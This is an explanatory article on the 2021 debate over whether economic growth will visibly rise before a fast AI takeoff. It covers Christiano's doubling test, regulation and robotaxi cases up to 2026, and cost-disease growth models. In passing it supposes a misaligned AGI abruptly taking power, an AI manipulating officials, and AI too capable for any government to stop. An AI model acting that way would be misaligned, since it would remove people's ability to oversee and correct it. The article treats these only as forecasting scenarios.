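# Predictions of little measured economic growth before a fast AI takeoff

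## The 2021 dispute over growth before takeoff

Some researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world also expect economic statistics to show almost no sign of it beforehand. They think world output will keep growing at about its usual pace until an AI system far more capable than people appears, and then ordinary economic life will stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended that prediction in a series of written conversations in September 2021. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman argued against it, expecting weaker AI to visibly speed up growth first.

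The dispute is about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP includes bread but not the flour used to make it, to avoid counting the flour twice. World output, the sum of all countries' GDP, has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, adjusted for inflation. Recessions and pandemics push output off this trend for a few years at a time, but so far output has returned to it.

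Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence to AI that far exceeds human abilities and dominates events. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. Davidson distinguishes two speeds that people often confuse. Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effects on the world grow. Davidson measures economic impact takeoff from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP to when it causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

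AI capabilities can take off faster or slower than their economic impact. AI might quickly surpass human ability while regulation and safety concerns keep it out of the economy. If those obstacles eased over decades, the impact takeoff would be slow. Alternatively, firms might adopt capable systems much faster than clumsy ones, so that fairly gradual technical progress produces sudden economic effects. Davidson's extreme example, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, is a world where regulation blocks nearly all economic effects until a misaligned AGI (one with goals its makers did not intend) suddenly takes power from humanity.

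Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* cites Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Because the definition assumes such wide use, software could meet it for years without changing measured growth.

### The doubling test

Christiano argued for gradual change in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He gave "slow takeoff" a definition that could be checked, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

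These intervals can be converted to annual growth rates. Output that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 15 years | 4.7% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Nothing in the lower half of that table is slow by past standards. In the historical series that Davidson's report draws on, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1977. The two doublings since took 23 and 19 years. A four-year doubling would need growth about four times as fast as in the fastest 15-year period on record. "Slow" makes sense only in comparison with the alternative, in which growth goes from 3% to 100% or more with almost nothing in between.

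The test measures how sharply growth accelerates, which Davidson restates as the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson treats a ratio of 4 or more as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow. Every doubling since 1913 has had a ratio below 2, and the four before that had ratios between 2 and 3. For the transition to advanced AI, Davidson's best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a more than 20% chance that one exceeds 8. That is less gradual than Christiano's guess of about 2.

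Recoveries complicate any such test. In a search through history for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes a near miss in the Middle Ages. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the preceding 1,200 years as a whole. However, output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the case differs from one in which a new technology speeds up growth. Yudkowsky had the same worry about a modern threshold and did not want a rebound from a pandemic year to count as AI-driven growth.

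Yudkowsky had paraphrased the test for slow takeoff as requiring the economy to double in four years before the "End Times" may begin. Christiano later corrected him in the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, saying that the four-year doubling need only come before a one-year doubling, and that most people would call the four-year doubling itself the end times. The AI advances that drive the four-year doubling could arrive right at its start, so takeoff can still count as slow even if very powerful AI exists before output has finished doubling.

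### The people and their positions

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued over a chat server until after midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Shulman, a researcher whose ideas had shaped much of Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI, joined on the evening of the 21st. MIRI posted the transcripts over the following weeks, including Shulman and Yudkowsky (2021) on 4 December and further instalments on 6 and 9 December. A later part of the series, between Christiano and Yudkowsky, covers a comment from 19 October and a conversation on 3 November.

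Christiano, who had left the AI company OpenAI earlier that year to found the Alignment Research Center, agreed with Cotra and Shulman that AI would become useful in steps. Before the most dangerous system existed, companies would already have found it profitable to build and sell systems that did the same things slightly worse or more slowly. Growth would then pick up first in manufacturing, chip-making, logistics and software, where regulators interfere less than in housing or medicine. Christiano expected AI to gain value gradually in many industries while investment rose quickly.

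They disagreed on some points. Shulman thought that broadly human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, in less than a year. He expected the growth to come before then, from weaker systems. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

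In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked Shulman how much weight to put on three people agreeing, and Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" at Open Philanthropy. Shulman replied that he had independently estimated which parts of the economy AI could reach. The agreement is therefore some evidence, but rather weaker evidence than three separate investigations would provide.

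### What Yudkowsky predicted

Christiano's essay had described the rival view as one where growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. In his comments of 14 September, the first part of his exchange with Christiano, he wrote that he mainly expected growth of 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and that "there's never a point with 3000%/year". He gave the 5% figure from memory, and Christiano put actual growth at 3% to 4%. In the same comments, Yudkowsky said he expected world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". A week later he told Shulman that he expected GDP to continue as usual until shortly before the end.

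Yudkowsky denied that AI would produce a stage of very fast but still recognisably economic growth, at 20% or 50% a year, before the decisive system arrived. He also denied that statisticians would ever record the explosion, since he expected nobody to be left to do so. This second denial makes the doubling test awkward to apply, because the test presupposes a one-year doubling at some point. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system over a few days as that doubling. On that reading, he thought it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come first.

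The prediction was firmer about the end than about the years before it. Late on the first night, Christiano proposed a different marker, 10% growth of world output in a single year before disaster, and called it very likely. Yudkowsky thought this "genuinely hard" to reach, but said his model did not rule it out. Existing machine-learning methods might spread to enough separate industries to produce 10% growth while progress toward AGI was slow. If that happened, and AI was clearly the cause, he would say that events looked much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He also allowed for "a very weird 2-year or 3-month period" in which half-brilliant systems existed but nobody would let them build houses.

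He could describe a world in which output doubles first. That world has open borders, no laws restricting the supply of housing or medical care, and new cities already built around driverless cars that work 99% of the time, with fences to keep other traffic out. He argued that none of this had happened in the real world. A change of policy on that scale would weaken the prediction even if AI developed exactly as he expected.

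Cotra doubted that Yudkowsky imagined much more abrupt progress in the technology than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years, and Christiano expected it to take roughly a couple of years. She suggested that much of their disagreement was about how large an effect AI systems would have before that step. In Davidson's terms, the two men overlapped somewhat on capability takeoff and differed sharply on impact. However, Christiano did not accept the two-hour end of Yudkowsky's range. He thought it obvious that an AI able to improve itself explosively in two hours would come years after one that needed two years.

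### The claims inside the prediction

Flat growth followed by a sudden end needs several things to be true, and Yudkowsky gave a reason for each.

Yudkowsky argued that laws would block uses of AI that could raise output. Governments already forbid some of the surest ways to raise output, he said, such as open borders and more housebuilding, and would forbid AI from building houses as well. In 2021, developers could design a vaccine in a day, and spent the remaining time getting permission to sell it.

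Slow sectors limit the growth of world GDP. GDP is the combined output of many small activities, and most products depend on several stages of production. A large improvement at one stage doesn't improve the others, so total output rises little.

Adoption takes years, because companies are slow to reorganise around a technology even where the law permits it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a company whose AI could drive a car well, but whose car would not get approval until a few years after the world had ended.

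Yudkowsky expected the decisive progress to happen inside laboratories, with the dangerous system being a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which were small projects relative to what people then spent on transport or weapons.

These limits would not apply to a takeoff, because a sufficiently capable AI would not need a licence, a customer or a supply chain. It could build its own molecular machinery and, as Yudkowsky put it, start "its own economy instead".

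Law, slow sectors and slow adoption each push measured growth down, so if one of them turns out to be weak, the others may still be enough to keep it low. The prediction depends more on the last two claims. If the final stretch of AI research needs the revenue and factories of a booming economy, a flat economy would hold back AI too. If permits, machinery and construction time constrain a superhuman system as they constrain everyone else, growth may stay near trend, with no sudden change.

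Christiano summed up Yudkowsky's case as economic friction from regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness. Yudkowsky added that the decisive system would be the first to cross a threshold in ability. He compared this to a nuclear reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more but grows without limit at 1.001, though the two designs are almost identical. Christiano called that family of models "bonkers" and offered to bet against it. Someone who believes in the friction but not in the threshold should expect AI to raise output slowly over a long period, with no abrupt end.

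### What growth figures could warn of

The dispute matters in practice because many people would treat a jump in economic growth as the sign that AI had become serious. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explains that if Christiano is right, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous, and there will be time to test systems slightly weaker than humans and involve governments. If Yudkowsky is right, conventional opinion may still place transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives, any safety method will have to work on the first try, and a government that waits for GDP to rise will act too late.

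According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, even people who expect growth to rise first have reason for caution, because economic measures lag behind capabilities and may not move until long after dangerous abilities exist. Davidson also points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, which makes a single developer more likely to gain a decisive advantage.

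However, flat growth alone is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He predicts it, but anyone would also expect it if AI were not very useful yet. Christiano complained that a bet on growth could never resolve in Yudkowsky's favour until the world ended. Yudkowsky asked what would make him suspect that Yudkowsky was right. In the talks with his colleagues, Christiano answered that he would suspect it if there were a large gap between what AI seemed technically able to do and what it was doing in practice, with systems that seem very smart but add little value. Checking for this gap requires tracking AI's abilities as well as economic output, since growth could be 3% with or without it.

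## Law and licensing as limits on what AI may do

Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting flat growth was that useful applications of AI require permission. In much of the economy, a firm must get approval before it can sell, build or operate something, and a better design does not speed up approval. AI may make a product much cheaper to develop, but output hardly changes if approvals limit supply.

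### How permission limits output

Yudkowsky's main example was vaccines. In his first night's exchange with Christiano, he pointed to AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but said it had not affected the real world much because researchers could already design a vaccine in a day. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about ten months to reach the public, so cutting the design stage from a day to an hour would have shortened that time by about 0.3%.

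Yudkowsky called the remaining months bureaucratic time, which is a slight overstatement. Researchers had to wait to see whether vaccinated volunteers caught the disease less often, and factories had to make the doses. One commenter on the transcript of Shulman and Yudkowsky estimated that immediate approval would have cut the ten months to about three. On that estimate, getting permission took most of the time, but some delay would have remained under any law.

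The law limits how many homes can be built. Suppose a city allows 1,000 new homes a year and AI halves the cost of building one. The city still gets only 1,000 homes a year, so prices stay about where they were, and most of the saving goes to whoever owns land with permission to build. GDP may still rise slightly, because some builders and materials become free for other work.

Yudkowsky said the costs of aircraft were mainly regulatory. If compliance made up, say, 80% of an aircraft's cost, AI that halved all other costs would lower the total by only 10%. Aircraft are a weaker example than housing, because compliance includes writing and checking documents, and AI can do some of that work.

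Yudkowsky expected the technology behind AGI to be able to drive cars, but he thought officials would keep it off the roads unless it could also manipulate them. Legal barriers can also reduce the value of a product that nobody bans. He gave the example of flawless machine translation, which would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place because those barriers are not all about language.

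If every AI product reaches the market three years late, output follows the same path three years later, so growth still picks up eventually. Delays can keep growth flat until takeoff only if they last longer than the time between useful AI and the decisive system. A permanent limit, such as a cap on the number of houses, holds output down however long that time is.

### Cleverness that gets round the rules

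Yudkowsky argued more broadly from these cases that improvements needing only a little cleverness no longer succeed in the economy, and that only cleverness "large enough to bypass bureaucratic structures" does. His example was digital money. E-gold, an early online currency backed by gold, was already illegal, so inventing a version 10% better would have earned nothing. Bitcoin has no central company for the authorities to close, and regulators did not stop it before its market value reached about a trillion dollars.

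If Yudkowsky is right, greater intelligence brings little economic return until an AI is so capable that no government can stop it. An AI that helps a firm do its work somewhat better would add little to output. Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution short of one able to overthrow governments. His argument about regulation therefore supports his predictions of both flat growth and a sudden end.

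Bitcoin is weak evidence for such a threshold. Its market value is the price of existing coins, so a trillion dollars of Bitcoin adds very little to a year's output. Yudkowsky himself noted that the rise of Bitcoin and Tesla shares had little effect on housing or steel production. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

There are also industries where small improvements are profitable and need no one's approval. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as AI companions or Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The disagreement is then about how much of the economy is lightly regulated like software rather than heavily regulated like housing.

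### Shulman's list of sectors

Christiano answered by listing things AI could help make: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. Shulman worked through the economy by industry, starting from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's breakdown of GDP. He did not accept that regulation "strangles all big GDP boosts". The table converts his rough industry sizes to shares of a US GDP of $22 trillion, about its level in early 2021.

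| Sector | Shulman's rough size | Share of US GDP | What he thought held AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | 9% or more | Which tasks robots can do cheaply enough |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | 1–4% | Robotics software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | 1–4% | Accident rates and cost |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | 5% | Mostly the cost of robots |
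| Software | Almost $500 billion | 2% | Almost no regulation of how firms write it |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | 5% or more | Little, in sales and management |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | 1–4% | Law, though firms can still build more efficiently |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a chat conversation, and the categories overlap, so adding the shares would double-count. Shulman also mentioned farm machinery and food processing, where the law already allowed software control, and sales and marketing, which he called big and fairly unregulated. He thought a large supply of very persuasive chatbots could more than double GDP by making sales, providing counselling and coaching manual workers through unfamiliar tasks.

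Tesla planned a more fully robotic factory, and Shulman said the plan failed because robots could not do enough of the tasks cheaply enough. Better AI would remove that kind of obstacle. Most of the other obstacles in the table are also technical, so on Shulman's account, progress in AI should raise output in most of these sectors without any change in the law.

Licensed professions such as medicine and law are a harder case for Shulman. He suggested that a licence holder could mechanically pass on the AI's advice. An AI might take a patient's history, propose a diagnosis and draft a prescription for a doctor to sign. Lawyers could do the same with contracts and court filings. The licensing rules would stay the same, and each professional would serve more people.

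Where the law requires a doctor to sign off on an AI's work, the time spent checking limits how many patients the doctor can see. If a consultation used to take twenty minutes and checking the AI's work takes five, a doctor can see at most four times as many patients, however good the AI becomes. A doctor who signed without checking would be answerable for mistakes that nobody had looked for. Licensing of this kind allows a large one-off gain in output but no further growth, unless legislators let the AI act alone.

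Yudkowsky said that Shulman's description listed optimistic elements and left out disasters, though he did not dispute the sectors one by one. He again gave the example of fenced cities for driverless cars, which nobody had built. Shulman replied that past growth figures already include the effects of a normal amount of folly, and that new technologies raised output despite it. He expected AI's effect on output to be large even if folly reduced it to a similar degree.

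Shulman's reply is reasonable, but it depends on lawmakers treating AI as they treated earlier machines. Some sectors on his list may be lightly regulated because no machine has yet threatened many jobs there, and lawmakers could add rules once one does.

### Covid vaccines and permissive countries

In September 2021, Yudkowsky used the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate what he saw as the errors produced by Shulman's way of reasoning. Someone who reasoned that way in early 2020, he suggested, would have predicted that some of the world's many regulators would allow vaccine factories well before the US Food and Drug Administration approved anything. They would also have expected a country such as Israel to pay a high price for early doses, and the results to lead other rich countries to stop regulating alike.

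Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The imaginary forecast also required regulators to become much better than usual, whereas his forecast for AI only required them to continue as they were. He had bet correctly that vaccine approval and rollout would be faster than ever before, but had lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic.

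Readers of the transcript debated whether the speed was a record. One pointed out that manufacturers had produced a vaccine for the 1957 influenza pandemic in about five months, and counted eleven months for Covid-19. Another replied that influenza is a special case, because manufacturers update the same vaccine every year. This reader cited a list of other important vaccines, in which the fastest, for rabies, took four years to go from research to distribution.

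Officials approved these vaccines in months instead of the usual years, but approval still took up most of the total time. This partly supports both men. Under strong pressure, regulators can move much faster than they usually do, which weakens the prediction of decades of stagnation. But if AI goes from useful to overwhelming within a year or two, even a ten-month approval would keep many products out of GDP.

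Christiano thought some governments would refuse to let people build things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky argued that every developed country rejects open borders, and that their regulators make the same mistakes more consistently than anyone could arrange on purpose.

The effect of one permissive country depends on the product. Shulman noted that manufacturing is mobile and companies put new factories in friendly places, so a country that allows fully automated factories can export the goods to countries that don't. Building a house or providing a taxi ride requires permission where the customer is. Vaccines can cross borders easily, but each country decides whether to approve them. Christiano's argument works well for manufactured goods but poorly for much of the service economy.

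### Dourado's version of the argument

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), argued that AI might change daily life without changing the economy much. Dourado did not predict a sudden takeoff. Dourado noted that computers, the internet and smartphones transformed office work while productivity grew slowly, and attributed the slow growth to obstacles in the largest industries that information technology does not affect.

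Local politics decides land-use policy, the main driver of housing costs in big cities. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Dourado noted that the Biden administration opposed cutting even one person from the crew of a cargo train, and that supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

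Dourado expected AI to disrupt media, where US law guarantees free entry and no one has to file an environmental statement. But media is perhaps 2% of world GDP, so even a very large increase there would add little to the total.

Several of these obstacles stem from industry behaviour or cost rather than law. Dourado blamed most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction within the industry. Estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most US homes in 2023 because they behaved as a cartel that the internet had failed to break. Dourado also doubted that construction robots would pay for themselves. Deregulation alone would not solve these problems, though better AI might help with some of them.

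Dourado and Shulman reach opposite conclusions partly because they looked at different industries. Their lists overlap mainly in driving, building and health care. Dourado picked large sectors where permission is hard to get, while Shulman spent most of his time on manufacturing, retail, finance and software, where permission is easier to get. Both could be right about the sectors they chose. If so, total growth depends on the size of each group and on how much the slow sectors hold back the fast ones.

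### What regulators had allowed by late 2026

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are the best test so far, because Yudkowsky named self-driving cars in advance and several governments have since had to decide whether to allow them. Many governments have. Waymo, the largest US operator and a sister company of Google, was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By spring 2026 it was giving 500,000, Oh reported for Sherwood News. In November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The cars share ordinary streets with other traffic, without the fences Yudkowsky had imagined.

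Federal rules have loosened too. Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported in July that US regulators had approved some vehicles without steering wheels and might allow ones without brake pedals. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that ten years would be enough for many countries to approve self-driving cars. It took less than three in parts of the United States, where Waymo was already selling rides by May 2024.

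Where the law allows robotaxis, technology and the supply of cars have determined how fast services grow. Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In late November, the forecasting service FutureSearch judged this very unlikely and forecast 550,000 to 700,000, citing new restrictions, recalls and pauses for storms. Competitors were much smaller. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Tesla's service still operated only in Austin in 2026, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a human safety monitor.

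California's freeway ban on Waymo is a legal limit on AI, but it was a response to driving errors. From 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways until the company shows that it has fixed them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described Waymo's recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

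But Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, where California's order did not apply. At the end of November it still had no lasting fix for closed lanes, and its recall of all 4,488 vehicles simply kept them off freeways. The company may have wanted to avoid further bans, but most likely its cars could not yet handle closed freeway lanes safely. The main limit on freeway driving was therefore the technology, and California's order enforced that limit.

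The mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions have kept Waymo's robotaxis out of New York City, Popa (2026) reported in June in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. The company was already operating in ten other US cities by then. In February, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have opened the rest of the state to robotaxis, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026).

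Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, found that the two companies spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in six months without getting everything they wanted. Much of the money probably had little to do with driverless cars, since an Uber-backed group that campaigned on insurance reported spending $12.7 million over the same period.

A clause in a Massachusetts economic development bill would have legalised driverless ride services, but the governor's office dropped it. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, attributed the change to pressure from labour groups, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers.

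In New York and Massachusetts, the law kept the service out, though winter weather might have restricted it even with a permit. These cases count against one part of Shulman's reply. In 2021 he described regulators as enthusiastic about self-driving cars that crash about as often as human drivers. Waymo now says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but some large markets still refuse them. The opposition came from people whose income was at stake, and making the cars safer does not reduce that opposition. If AI begins to replace workers in shops, warehouses or offices, similar campaigns could bring new rules to sectors that Shulman considered open.

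China suspended new robotaxi permits after about a hundred robotaxis went out of control in Wuhan, and began issuing them again within a few months, in July 2026 (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) links the freeze to an incident involving Baidu, the Chinese technology company, and reports that its competitor Momenta then received a licence to test in Shenzhen. A failure of the technology caused the freeze, which was far shorter than the multi-year approvals Yudkowsky had in mind.

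Baidu was meanwhile expanding abroad. It began road tests in London in July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). It was also running trials in Hong Kong, where the government had issued seven pilot licences covering 63 vehicles by June, according to Lam's *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (2026). Christiano was right that some jurisdictions would grant permission, but a licence for a few dozen cars doesn't let a technology grow large enough to affect output.

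The effect of regulation is easy to overstate, as the case of EHang, a Chinese maker of pilotless passenger aircraft, shows. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) reported that EHang withdrew its annual revenue forecast of 600 million yuan after regulators became more cautious in late June. But its revenue for January to June was only 104 million yuan, about 26% less than a year earlier. Most of that period came before regulators became more cautious, so EHang was already struggling for other reasons.

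Even if every ban on robotaxis ended at once, GDP would hardly change for some time, because companies would still have to finance and build the cars, as they do where robotaxis are already legal. At an assumed $20 a ride, 500,000 rides a week bring in about $520 million a year, less than 0.002% of a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion. With 4,488 cars, that many rides works out to about 16 per car per day. At the same rate, operators would need roughly 260,000 cars to bring in 0.1% of GDP, and the net gain would be smaller because many of the rides would replace trips with human drivers.

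## How slow sectors such as housing and health care limit total growth

Taxi rides are a tiny part of the economy, so even perfect robotaxis would barely change GDP. AI that transformed much larger industries would also have a limited effect, because as an industry's products become cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever is still expensive. Further improvements in the cheap products then add less to total output. If housing and medical care stay expensive because the law restricts their supply, as Yudkowsky expected, rapid progress elsewhere may barely raise GDP.

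### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. Farms and factories produce more per worker every decade, but a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. A concert therefore costs more and more compared with a shirt or a loaf of bread. Economists call this cost disease, and it also affects nursing, teaching and other work where productivity improves slowly.

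An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. Suppose 30% of spending goes to sectors growing at 10% a year and 70% to sectors growing at 1%. Total growth is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%. If the fast sectors' share later falls to 10%, total growth falls to 1.9%, although no sector has slowed down.

Farming has already become vastly more productive, and its share of GDP has been falling toward zero. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

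A product can limit total growth even if its production is fully automated. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* describes an economy with two goods. Output of the first doubles every year, but that good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, and output of the second stays constant. GDP then grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year. Homes in a city with a fixed number of building plots would have the same effect as the second good, even if robots built them.

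### A worked example

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. If it is 1, people respond to a small fall in a good's relative price by buying proportionally more of it, so its share of spending stays the same. If it is below 1, their purchases rise by a smaller proportion, and the cheaper good's share falls. The elasticity between housing and software is probably low, since few families would give up a bedroom because software became free.

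Suppose AI multiplies output tenfold in sectors that make up 30% of spending, while the other 70% stands still. Let *s* be the fast sectors' initial share of spending, *m* the multiple by which their output rises, and σ the elasticity. In the formula economists normally use for this, total output rises by a factor of

[*s* × *m*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes *m*^*s*. Total output then rises by a factor of 10^0.3, which is almost exactly 2.

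With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula simplifies to 1/(*s*/*m* + 1 − *s*). Total output rises by a factor of 1/(0.03 + 0.7) = 1.37, or 37%. Buyers take ten times as much of the fast sectors' products only if the relative price falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. The ratio of spending on those products to spending on everything else therefore falls from 30:70 to 3:70, which leaves them with 3/73, or about 4%, of total spending.

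If AI made output in the fast sectors unlimited, *s*/*m* would shrink to zero, but total output would rise by only 43% (1/0.7 = 1.43) because the other 70% of the economy would still limit it.

| Output of the fast sectors | Total output | Fast sectors' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | 0% |

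Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold improvement adds less than 4% to total output. Someone who watched only GDP would have trouble telling these two economies apart, even though their AI might be very different.

The result also depends on how statisticians weight the sectors. At the old prices, total output would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 = 3.7 times as large. US statisticians update the weights every year, so they would report growth close to 37%. Updated weights better measure what buyers gain, because the tenth unit of a good is usually worth less to them than the first.

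GDP growth doesn't fully measure changes in living standards, though. On Epoch AI's podcast, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell imagined an economy that produces only horses. Its GDP could double repeatedly without people living as well as a typical American does now, because no number of horses makes up for the goods they lack. AI that invents new kinds of goods could therefore change lives more than GDP growth would suggest. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) similarly argues that total growth could stagnate while AI transforms broad sectors and greatly raises living standards. Coey thought it more useful to ask how much AI would raise productivity in each sector.

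### How much of the economy AI must reach

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI must make output unlimited in half the economy to double total output, since 1/(1 − *s*) = 2 when *s* is 50%. If AI raises output only tenfold, it must do so in about 56% of the economy. With an elasticity of 1, a tenfold rise in 30% of the economy is enough. The next table shows how total output depends on the share of the economy where AI makes output unlimited.

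| Share of spending AI reaches | Total output, elasticity 0.3 | Total output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few slow activities. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well. Growth could stay modest while AI took over half the economy, then rise steeply as it took over the last activities. How steeply growth rose would depend on how quickly AI went from 80% to 100% of the economy.

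However, cost disease limits the size of the gain, not its speed. A 37% gain spread over ten years would add about 3 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling the usual rate. Over four years, it would raise growth to about 11%, above the 10% that Christiano offered as a marker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) similarly argued in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that bottleneck arguments often leave room for large one-off gains. Growth would stay flat only if AI reached just a small part of the economy or spread slowly.

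### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) used an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between production tasks. They call tasks that are hard to replace "weak links", because the scarcest one limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti base their choice partly on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of that research put the average elasticity of substitution at 0.3, and two recent papers found ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

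They also use computers as evidence. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than firms' use of it grew, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. This is good evidence about ordinary computers but weaker evidence about AI, because firms could spend money that now goes to wages on an AI system that can do a whole job.

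None of these estimates measures how readily households would give up housing or medical care for other goods. Yudkowsky's examples depend on that elasticity, which could be higher or lower than 0.3.

### Models of AI and growth

Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy with an elasticity below 1, in which either workers or machines perform each task. Automation raises machines' share of income by giving them more tasks, but also lowers it by making the products of those tasks cheap. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, these effects balance. Growth is then steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of GDP even when machines do nearly all tasks.

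In that model, an economy can automate almost all its work without growth ever speeding up. But this result depends on automation proceeding at a constant pace. Faster automation would bring faster growth, and Aghion and colleagues said that economists did not know enough to predict the pace.

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti first calculated that if AI made software output unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3.

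They then considered all work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they assumed accounts for a third of GDP. The effect of unlimited output there depends heavily on the elasticity. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75.

Their full model lets automation speed up research, which produces better machines and leads to more automation. They ran two main versions of it:

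| | If AI continues past automation | If all machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
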